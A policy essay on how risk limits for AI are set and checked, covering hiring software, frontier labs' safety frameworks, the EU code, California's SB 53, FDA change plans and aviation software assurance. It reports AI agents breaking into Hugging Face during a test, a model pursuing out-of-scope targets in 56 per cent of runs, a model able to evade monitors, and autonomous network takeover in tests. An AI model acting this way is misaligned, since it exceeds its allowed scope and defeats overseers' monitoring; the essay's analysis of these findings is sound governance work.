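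As in medicine, an average score can hide unequal treatment. If a group makes up 0.1 per cent of applicants and the program wrongly rejects every one of them, its overall accuracy falls by only a tenth of a percentage point. *Standardised bias?*, an analysis of the standards bodies' role, therefore lists feasibility, legitimacy and fundamental rights among the limits of standardisation.

Rights law allows some weighing of interests. Governments may restrict most rights if the restriction is proportionate, and a hiring test that disadvantages one group can be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and is necessary. The draft on risk management has an annex on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights, which covers how protection varies between rights, but the annex is only guidance. Courts also hear both sides before weighing such interests, while a provider's staff may weigh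 them without ever meeting an applicant.

It would be better to separate conduct that is never acceptable from ordinary errors. Lowering an applicant's rank because of ethnicity, for example, should be ruled out however rarely it happens. But every way of choosing among 2,000 applicants overlooks some good ones, so a rule that tolerated no errors would prohibit hiring. A limit on the rate of these ordinary errors is reasonable, provided that each group has its own limit.

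Defenders of the open wording can reply that no single number would suit exam marking, credit scoring and power grids. For predicting job performance, 95 per cent accuracy would be excellent. But a face recognition system that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the 100,000 people passing through a station each day would produce 5,000 false alarms.

This is a good argument against one number for all high-risk AI, but not against a number for each use. The FDA accepted specific goals for one eye test, and nobody expected them to apply to other devices, such as insulin pumps. For hiring software, the Commission could specify which groups to compare, how many applications to test, and how large a gap between groups a provider must justify to an authority before selling the software. Article 15 already requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. A first figure would be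 partly arbitrary, as the four-fifths ratio was, but applicants and employers could see it and argue for a different one.

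## Risk limits for the most capable general-purpose models

A regulator could set an error limit for hiring software because the software does one job. The most capable general-purpose models write code, answer medical questions and operate other programs, so a regulator would learn little about the other tasks from the error rate on one. The worst harms also depend on things outside the model, such as how many criminals want to use it and how well their targets defend themselves.

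Developers mostly base risk limits for the most capable general-purpose models on what the models can do. A model that can't find security flaws can't help with an attack that depends on finding them, and the developer can test for that capability before release. But such limits work best while models are weak. Once a model has the capability, safety depends on the safeguards around it, and the developer has to estimate how likely those safeguards are to fail.

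Capability is also a poor guide to what a model does without being asked. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI later simulated that test and added tempting targets outside the assigned task. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56 per cent of runs without its usual safeguards, while the newer and more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. A limit based on capability alone would have wrongly ranked Astra as the more dangerous of the two in this respect.

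### What the EU code leaves to the company

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice, covers severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Measure 3.4 requires companies that sign the code to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, such as large cyberattacks. They can give the estimate in numbers, such as a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros, or in words, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact.

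Under Measure 4.1, the company defines tiers for each risk. A tier is mainly a level of capability, though it can also include a model's tendencies or an estimate of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company must also describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. It must then explain why its use of the tiers keeps each risk, and all the risks together, acceptable.

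The company must also leave a safety margin, because testers may miss some of what a model can do, the model may improve after the test, and users may get around the safeguards. Suppose a tier starts at a 20 per cent success rate at some attack. If better tools could double the model's success rate, the company should act when the model reaches 10 per cent in the company's own tests.

Measure 4.2 allows the company to continue developing, using or selling the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must reduce them before continuing, for instance by adding safeguards or restricting the model, and then repeat the assessment.

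Under the code, each company chooses its own tiers, the size of its margins, and the probability that counts as acceptable. Two companies could place their top cyber tiers at very different levels and both comply, as long as each could justify its choice. The AI Act gives makers of hiring software similar freedom, but the code brings more outside scrutiny. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, receives the unredacted framework and a report explaining why each model's risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that conclusion.

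### One cyberattack tier from scenario to release

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a scenario from Meta's safety framework in which AI software breaks into a fully patched company network and completes the attack, quickly or for much less than criminals charge. A hypothetical developer could turn a scenario like this into a limit as follows.

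Suppose the developer worries that a gang without expert hackers could use its model to shut down an electricity distributor and cause more than $1 billion in damage. The gang lacks the skill to get from the first break-in to control of the distributor's machines, so the developer needs to measure whether a model can do this. The developer places a model in its top cyber tier if the model can take over a well-defended network in at least 20 per cent of attempts. With the safety margin, the developer will act when a model succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts.

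To test the model, the developer builds five simulated networks and lets the model attack each 20 times. The developer switches off the safeguards, because criminals may find a way around them, and gives the model the best tools available. The model succeeds in 14 of the 100 attempts. That is below 20 per cent but above 10, so the developer treats the tier as reached.

The developer now trains the model to refuse such requests, adds software that detects attacks in progress, and reserves the strongest abilities for security firms it has checked. Outside testers pose as criminal groups, and 2 per cent of them get past the safeguards for long enough to run an attack. The tier can't tell the developer whether 2 per cent is low enough. That depends on how many groups try and what happens when one succeeds, which is where probability enters the decision. Suppose 200 groups a year try, one in ten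 of those who get past the safeguards takes over a real network, and one takeover in 50 causes more than $1 billion in damage:

200 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.008 such attacks per year

This is about one every 125 years. With a risk threshold of one in 100 years, the developer could release the model. With a threshold of one in 1,000 years, it would first have to improve the safeguards until they failed against no more than 0.25 per cent of groups. Without a threshold, it could call either level of risk acceptable.

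The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If three times as many groups tried and each was three times as likely to get past the safeguards, the expected frequency would rise to one attack every 14 years. The developer can measure how often its safeguards fail against testers, but it has to rely on police and intelligence agencies for the number of groups. It should also subtract attacks that would have succeeded without its model. Even so, the calculation shows which assumptions the decision to release the model depends on, and outsiders can dispute each one.

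### Four company frameworks

Company frameworks are conditional promises, in which a capability or risk triggers a response. The table summarises four frameworks, using the 2025 texts for Google DeepMind and xAI.

| Company | What triggers action | What follows | Notable revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability thresholds in areas such as weapons and AI research | Stronger safeguards; until 2026, also a pause in training if these were not ready | February 2026: dropped the promise to pause on its own |
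| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | April 2025: removed persuasion from the risks it tracks |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research | A recommended level of security, and a list of possible safeguards | September 2025: added manipulation |
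| xAI | Risk of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | The company "may" temporarily shut down the system | August 2025: removed the specific capability thresholds in its draft |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has some of the most detailed cyber thresholds. A model has High capability if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and use of security flaws that matter in practice. A model has Critical capability if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

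Google DeepMind's levels are vaguer. Stelling and colleagues note that they correspond to a "heightened risk of severe harm", which the framework doesn't define. The company considers its levels for misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) exploratory, so they have no criteria for acceptable risk.

Anthropic made the most important revision. Its earlier policy committed it to pause the training of more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Version 3, published in February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and drops the unilateral promise to pause. The company argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued. That may be true, but Anthropic's limit now depends on what its competitors do. A limit is most useful when competitors are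 pressing ahead, because a company is then most tempted to accept more risk.

The earlier frameworks had moved in this direction. Anthropic's 2025 text said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without them, since its contribution to the risk would be small. OpenAI has a similar clause with stricter conditions. The company must confirm that the other model exists, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

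xAI's revision is hard to interpret. The company released its Grok 4 model in July 2025, and a month later published a final framework without the thresholds from its draft. Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds, according to Stelling and colleagues. This doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds for that reason, but the final text gives the public no way to check whether the model would have failed. The EU code addresses this problem by requiring companies to keep a log of what they changed and why.

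### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI assessed 12 frameworks in 2025. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions. For each criterion, a framework scored 0 per cent if it didn't mention the subject and 100 if it met the highest standard, with five steps in between. A promise that the company "will" do something earned more than a statement that it "may consider" doing so. Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others checked the scores.

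The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic's 2025 policy, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the industry's best existing commitment on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median, so the low scores don't only reflect a demanding benchmark.

All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Meta scored highest at 22 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 16 and xAI at 13. Most described the kind of harm they wanted to avoid, and a few gave its size, but none combined that size with a probability they would accept. None set a clear numerical requirement for safeguards either, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's rules. None of the 12 frameworks therefore had a limit against which to judge the invented developer's 2 per cent.

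The exact ranking deserves less weight. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the company from the United Arab Emirates that came third. The researchers also scored companies' written promises rather than their conduct, so a company could score well with thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model, or score badly because it never mentions the careful tests it runs. But the finding that the documents lack probabilities doesn't depend on the scoring, and anyone can check it by reading them.

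### What California and New York require

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to write, publish and follow such frameworks. Each framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively within the company. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and describe the role of any outside evaluators. New York's amended RAISE Act imposes similar duties.

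SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a model that escapes the control of its developer or user, or a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The last condition seems to exclude attacks that a gang directs itself while using a model.

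Companies have chosen other sizes of harm for their own frameworks:

| Document | Size of harm | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | None given |
| xAI's framework | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | None given |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | None given |

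A risk limit must specify a probability as well as a severity. Suppose one model has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing a disaster with 60 deaths, and another has a 1 in 10 million chance. The first is a million times more likely to cause such a disaster, but the harm exceeds SB 53's severity threshold in both cases. SB 53 covers only "material" risks, which probably excludes the second model, but it doesn't specify how probable a disaster must be for the risk to count as material. Britain's criterion of 50 deaths for major industrial sites works as a limit because it includes a frequency.

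California's SB 53 allows a developer to release a model that poses a material risk, as long as the developer assesses the risk and follows its own framework. New York's legislature originally prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Amendments later replaced this definition with California's and removed the prohibition.

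A duty to follow one's own framework also gives companies a reason to make vague promises. A company that promises to stop training at a certain test score risks a fine if it doesn't, because a court can recognise the breach, whereas a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is hard to break. Stelling and colleagues add that the law is unclear about what would count as violating a framework.

Companies can also choose which of their promises to put in the legal document. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties and designated it as its framework under Californian law (OpenAI, 2026). It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own approach. The promise to halt development at the Critical level is in the Preparedness Framework, so California might find it hard to enforce.

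### When a model reached the top tier

OpenAI had to apply its Critical threshold for the first time in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all agentic use of the model for risky actions. Acting before the danger was confirmed is a safety margin of the kind the EU code requires.

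The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but on 18 August its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as future work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was under way. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the stricter rules. OpenAI had paused part of its frontier training for two weeks to secure its research systems after the Hugging Face break-in, not because of Astra's rating.

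OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later. Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, initially restricted its advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, and paid for much more monitoring. But the company wrote the safeguards that would justify continuing, tested them, and decided that they were good enough, and the framework did not require anyone outside OpenAI to agree.

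The published evidence on these safeguards mostly shows improvement over the previous model. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker tried ten different jailbreaks and each had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, at least one would work 59 per cent of the time. Other safeguards, such as software that detects misuse, might still stop the attack, but OpenAI didn't publish how often all the safeguards fail together. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to.

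Whether Astra had reached the threshold was partly a matter of judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems. In expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and in an operating system, and built working attacks on both. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model's success rate on hard tasks with real systems was 39 per cent, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any task in the most difficult class. OpenAI took the more cautious view and treated the threshold as reached.

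Stronger evidence came in December from the British government's AI Security Institute. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute says the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The result is most relevant to the second way to reach the threshold, which is to carry out a new attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

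GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The article also cautions that no security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the institute had switched off the cyber safeguards. The test therefore measured what the model can do, which is what the tier describes, but not the chance that a criminal could get the public version to do it. In the invented developer's calculation, the result is evidence for the share of takeovers that succeed, but not for the other three numbers.

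The British result had no legal effect on either model, because the institute has no rules to enforce, and GPT-6 Astra had already been on the market for three months. It did change the advice to possible victims. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

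A model that reaches the top tier also creates a problem under the EU code, which requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has three cyber tiers, and the highest has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold, so a model rated Critical has reached all three. To comply, OpenAI would have to add a fourth tier after seeing the model's test results, which would remove much of the value of setting limits in advance.

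### Should companies write the tiers?

The best argument for company-set tiers is that they existed before any others did. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, almost two years before California had a law on frontier models. Companies also see their models first and can revise a tier within weeks, while a legislature that had defined dangerous cyber capability in 2023 would probably have chosen a test that current models pass easily. Nobody yet knows the best way to define these tiers, so it helps that several companies are trying different ones. A company could score 54 per cent by copying its competitors' best commitments, which shows that some of these approaches are worth adopting.

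Risk tiers can also restrain the companies that write them. OpenAI gave its own model its worst rating, Critical, announced this before anyone forced it to, and accepted delays and extra costs. If it had cared only about publicity, it would have had little reason to restrict access to the model's abilities, even though the rating could also advertise how powerful the model is.

However, the same company defines the tier, tests the model, judges the safeguards and profits from the release. The standard for safeguards is especially weak. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch objected that OpenAI's requirement for safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk could describe the right standard for any level of danger. The phrase restates the goal without giving a test that safeguards could fail. Astra's release depended on that phrase, because once a model has crossed a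 capability threshold, only the standard for safeguards can keep it off the market.

Separate tiers also make companies hard to compare. The same model might trigger a halt in development at OpenAI but only a possible temporary shutdown at xAI. The public can't tell from the labels which company accepts more risk, and a company with strict tiers may lose customers to one with lax tiers.

A regulator could keep most of the advantages by setting a common minimum that defines one tier for each severe risk, states how often the safeguards may fail once a model reaches that tier, and requires an outside body to confirm the result before release. Companies could add stricter tiers of their own. OpenAI has already accepted part of this principle. Its September 2026 *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says structured safety documentation should be required before frontier training with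 reinforcement learning continues.

A regulator would need staff who understand the models about as well as the developers do. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit, with salaries high enough to recruit them. The regulator would also have to update its tests quickly. In April 2026, the British institute reported the first model to complete an attack on its simulation of a small, weakly defended network. By December, two models had completed attacks on the hardest network it had built.

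## Safety duties at each stage of development

A test before release can't catch a decline in performance that happens a year later. Development standards therefore give developers duties from the first design until the system is withdrawn, and require them to keep records that an inspector can check.

### One alarm from design to withdrawal

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a guide for manufacturers, describes hypothetical intensive care software that reads a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a bedside monitor and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The figures below are invented.

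The manufacturer first writes down which patients the alarm is for and who will respond to it, then lists the hazards. These include missed emergencies and false alarms, which are dangerous because nurses start to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong. At five false alarms per bed per day, a ward with 20 beds would have one about every 14 minutes. The manufacturer records the hazards in a hazard log, which links each hazard to a safeguard and each safeguard to a test. If the log omits a hazard, such as a sensor that slips off unnoticed, nobody will design or test a safeguard for it, and the omission is hard to repair later.

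Next, the company collects recordings from similar patients, and clinicians mark when each patient became unstable. The company documents where the data came from, what it left out and how the clinicians settled disagreements. The FDA also wants it to keep the test data away from the people who develop the model. An easy mistake is to divide the recordings by hour instead of by patient. Parts of one patient's stay then end up in both the training and test data, and the model scores well partly because it was trained on data from that patient.

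During training, the company keeps the exact data, code and settings behind each version. If a hospital later reports that the alarm misses emergencies in patients with pacemakers, the company will need these records to find out whether the training data included any such patients.

A company developing an AI alarm for hospital emergencies should write down the pass marks before testing and keep the results of failed tests as well as successful ones. It should also try the alarm on a real ward, because detecting every emergency doesn't help if nurses can't tell the alarm's sound from others.

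At release, a named manager signs a decision that the residual risk is acceptable, and the instructions list the patients and monitors that the tests covered. The alarm can still fail if a hospital connects it to a monitor that the tests didn't cover, so the company tracks false alarms, missed emergencies and complaints for each version in use. Such tracking often fails because nobody has to act on the data, so the plan needs to set a figure that triggers an investigation and name the person responsible for it.

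When the company withdraws the alarm, it needs a list of every ward that has it and confirmation that each has stopped using it. But if a hospital has cut its night staff because it relied on the alarm, switching the alarm off at once could do more harm than leaving it on for another month.

### Changing the alarm after release

A medical device manufacturer in the United States normally needs a new FDA review for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety, which discourages frequent improvements. The manufacturer can now ask the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The plan lists specific changes, how each will be made and tested, and their benefits and risks. If a listed change passes its tests, the manufacturer can release it without another review. The FDA's guidance on these plans, reissued in August 2025, remains non-binding.

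Apple has a plan of this kind for software that looks for irregular heart rhythms in data from its watch. According to Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*, the plan defines "the region of potential changes" to the algorithms and how Apple will check them.

In the FDA's alarm example, the manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies. The guidance leaves the figures blank. If the original alarm detects 90 per cent of emergencies, the plan might contain these terms:

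- **Permitted change:** retraining the same model on new recordings from the same kinds of patients and monitors.
- **Test:** 1,000 emergencies in patients whose recordings the developers have never used.
- **Acceptance limit:** significantly fewer false alarms, and a 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity that stays above 87 per cent.
- **Return to the old version:** on any ward where false alarms exceed five per bed per day for a week.

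Suppose the retrained model cuts false alarms from five to three per bed per day and detects 895 of the 1,000 emergencies, a sensitivity of 89.5 per cent. The lower bound of the confidence interval is about 87.5 per cent, so the change passes. If the company had tested only 200 emergencies and detected 179, the sensitivity would be the same, but the lower bound would be about 85 per cent and the change would fail.

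If a change fails its test, the company has to record the result and leave the change out. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. The company makes that judgement itself, so an inspector should look closely at any repeated test.

The FDA's example compares the new version with the original device, which prevents a gradual decline. If each update only had to stay within three percentage points of the previous one, five updates that each lost two points could reduce sensitivity from 90 to 80 per cent without failing a test.

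Even an improvement can fall outside the plan. In one of the FDA's scenarios, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The company can't add prediction to the alarm's approved uses without a new review, because the plan doesn't include a method for testing it.

The guidance is weakest on returning to the old version. Its only question on this is whether the company has criteria for doing so, "if applicable". Going back may also fail to solve the problem. If a hospital buys new sensors and false alarms rise to seven per bed per day, the old version may do just as badly, since it was also trained on signals from the old sensors. The company would have to test the old version on the new signals before restoring it, and the ward would need another way to monitor its patients in the meantime.

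### What five process standards require

International standards turn these stages into requirements that an auditor can check, but they don't all examine the same thing.

| Standard | Subject | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation that develops or uses AI | A policy, assigned responsibilities, assessments of risk and impact, and internal audits |
| ISO/IEC 5338 | The life cycle of an AI system | Defined processes from first idea to retirement, including work on data and continuous validation |
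| ISO 14971 | Medical devices | Hazard analysis, risk estimates, safeguards and a decision on residual risk, with updates from experience in use |
| IEC 62304 | Medical software | Planning, design, testing and maintenance, with more work where a failure could injure someone more seriously |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Safety requirements for the AI component, control of its data, and a reasoned argument that it is safe enough |

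A company can hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 and still sell a dangerous alarm, because the auditor examines how the company manages its work. ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 address the product much more directly. Together they cover most of the alarm's life, but IEC 62304 dates from 2006 and provides little guidance on training data. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers data directly and would be a better model for the alarm, although it was written for cars. None of these standards sets a maximum failure rate, and neither do the EU's draft harmonised standards.

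### General-purpose models before and after release

The stages overlap for general-purpose models, because a company may use a model for its own work long before selling it. To address this, Measure 1.2 of the European Commission's code of practice has signatories run lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout the model's life. Signatories choose and justify these points themselves. A trigger point can be an amount of training compute, a date, a stage of development, wider access for users or a new tool.

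A company might run automated tests each time the training compute doubles, to catch new abilities. It might test again before connecting the model to the internet, because new access can make a model more dangerous without further training. For example, a model that can write malicious code is a greater risk once it can also run that code on the company's servers. If one of these light tests gives a worrying result, the company has to look more closely or carry out a full assessment, in which it judges each risk by its own criteria, such as capability tiers. The code requires a full assessment at least before the model goes on the market.

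Measure 3.5 covers monitoring after release. Companies can collect reports from users, pay people who find flaws, or search online forums for signs of misuse. They must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. Without the less protected version, evaluators could test only what the safeguards let through. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally may not delay the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. However, each company sets the criteria for choosing its evaluators, and the code requires only an "adequate number" of them.

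Someone at the company also has to act on the findings. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code divides this work into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. With this division, the manager who owns a risk should not be the only person who checks it.

Rules that apply only at release don't cover anything that happens earlier. If staff start using a model in January and the company starts selling it in July, the rules don't apply for those six months. They never apply to a model the company doesn't release. Yet thieves can steal an unreleased model, and employees can let it write code for its successor or act on the company's systems. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began in one of OpenAI's own tests, and no customer was involved.

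The EU code is better than a rule that applies only at release, because companies may continue developing or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. But before release, companies are certain to run only the lighter tests, and the detailed report to the AI Office isn't due until the model goes on the market. It would be more reasonable to require a full assessment before a company first gives a new model broad access to its systems than to require one for every internal version, which would be slow and wasteful.

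### Why aircraft software has no failure rate

Aviation has the most experience with rules of this kind. It limits how often failures may affect the aircraft, but its software standard, DO-178C, assigns no probability of failure to the software itself. *Introduction to DO-178C* (2022), by Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing aircraft software, points out that there is no agreed way to calculate such a probability for design errors.

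DO-178C instead bases the amount of checking on how much harm the software could do. Level A covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, level B covers hazardous failures and level C covers major ones. According to Rapita Systems, level A has 71 objectives, such as reviewing the requirements and tracing the code back to them. Level B has 69 and level C has 62. Someone independent of the developers has to check 33 of the objectives at level A, 21 at level B and 8 at level C.

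The difference between the top two levels is surprisingly small. Aviation regulators allow hazardous failures 100 times as often as catastrophic ones, but level A has only two more objectives than level B and 12 more independent checks. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, calls the link between extra checking and a lower failure rate a conundrum. He suggests treating the checks as evidence that the software contains no dangerous errors at all:

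chance of failure ≤ chance that the software is imperfect × chance that imperfect software fails

Nuclear regulators assume that software is imperfect and require enough testing to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, so they rely entirely on careful development to avoid errors. Rushby doubts that this limits failures to one in a billion hours. From known incidents, he guessed that recent aircraft software failed about once in ten million hours, or more often. If extensive flight testing reduces the risk a thousandfold, the development process itself would have reduced the chance of imperfection to only 1 in 10,000.

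Some of the checks reveal little about trained models. At level A, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If software raises the wing spoilers only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has armed the system, three tests are enough. A neural network's code contains few such decisions. It mostly multiplies and adds, so a few tests could run every line without showing whether the network recognises a runway.

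### Learning assurance

Nobody can trace an individual parameter of a neural network back to a requirement. EASA addresses this with "learning assurance", which *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) describes as the agency's equivalent of development assurance for traditional software. Learning assurance moves much of the checking to the data and the training.

The developer of a runway-recognition system first defines its operating conditions, such as the weather, light and types of runway it must handle. Four kinds of weather, three levels of light and five types of runway make 60 combinations, and even a million pictures might include none of a narrow runway in snow at dusk. The developer has to show that the data cover the operating conditions, that the network works on pictures that weren't used to train it, and that small disturbances don't cause errors.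 EASA (2026) advises authorities to ask how developers selected and labelled the data, and how they will notice if conditions change after deployment.

These rules are still in draft. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed new issue of its guidance that adds reinforcement learning and operations with no person present, and took comments until August. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) notes criticism that developers can verify some of EASA's objectives only by experiment and others not at all. EASA should rewrite or drop any objective that developers cannot verify, since a company could only pretend to meet it.

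SAE International and EUROCAE are preparing a joint aviation standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standard's committee, explains that the first version will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. As in DO-178C, the developer's duties grow with the harm a failure could cause, but the standard also requires the model to meet set performance thresholds. It goes no higher than level C, so developers couldn't use it for a vision system whose failure could cause an aircraft to fly into the ground.

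The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee missed its June 2026 target. As of December, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with publication due on the 31st.

### When the specification is unsafe

A good process can still produce a dangerous system if the developer specifies the wrong behaviour. Rushby found in 2011 that essentially all flight software failures came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. The Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019 mostly followed this pattern.

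Boeing first designed the 737 MAX's MCAS software for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It would push the nose down only if the aircraft was at a steep angle to the airflow and under strong acceleration, and it could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the acceleration condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. After these changes, a single faulty angle sensor could repeatedly trigger a much larger tail movement.

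The software largely did what Boeing had specified. One exception was the warning meant to appear when the two angle sensors disagreed, which didn't work on most of the aircraft because of an error in the display software. Boeing discovered the error in 2017 but left it for a later update. Checking code against requirements should catch an error like that, but for MCAS it would only have confirmed that the software pushed the nose down as specified.

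Aviation rules require more than correct code. In its 2024 guide, the FAA tells manufacturers to confirm that the requirements themselves are complete and correct, and that crews will recognise a problem and respond in time. The hazard analysis for Boeing's 737 MAX assumed that pilots would respond within seconds. A congressional investigation later found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

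Defenders of process rules can reply that such records let investigators trace errors. Investigators could identify the assumption about pilots and the reliance on one sensor, and regulators could check that the redesign dealt with both. MCAS now compares two sensors and activates only once for each event. For a neural network, similar records could help investigators find a gap in the training data or a hazard the developers had missed, even if nobody could explain the network's calculations.

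This is a good reason to require records, but the simulator result was nearly six years old when the first aircraft crashed. Records can prevent accidents only if they are read by someone who has the power to stop a release and doesn't depend on its success. Engineers who work for the manufacturers do much of the checking for the FAA. Rushby thought this was defensible, because these engineers know their systems better than outsiders and there are more of them. The MAX is strong evidence that they need closer supervision.

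Aviation's safety record also can't show how well DO-178C would work elsewhere. Rushby attributes part of that record to a few experienced companies, thorough accident investigations, and aircraft generations 10 or 20 years apart. AI developers release new models every few months and have much less experience with safety engineering, so the same requirements would probably protect people less.

The first version of ARP6983/ED-324 leaves out human factors, which EUROCAE is preparing to cover in a separate report. Postponing the subject is risky, since the most damaging assumption about MCAS concerned how quickly pilots would react.

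## Testing whether a limit has been met

Careful development makes failures rarer, but a company's development records don't contain a failure rate. To check whether a system meets a numerical limit, somebody has to run it and count the failures, and a stricter limit takes longer to check.

### How many trials a limit needs

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If the tester accepts a chance a of passing a system that fails at rate p, the number of failure-free trials has to be at least

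n = ln(1/a) / p

For a 5 per cent chance of error, ln(1/a) is almost exactly 3, so the tester needs about 3/p trials. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 takes about 300 trials in a row without a failure. Statisticians call this 95 per cent confidence, which means a system exactly at the limit would pass only one time in 20.

| Limit | Failure-free testing needed | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
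| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years for 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour |
| 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour (EU, driverless vehicles) | 30 million hours | Nearly 7 years for 1,500 vehicles, each running 3,000 hours a year |
| 10⁻⁹ failures per hour (aviation) | 3 billion hours | 1,000 years for 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year |

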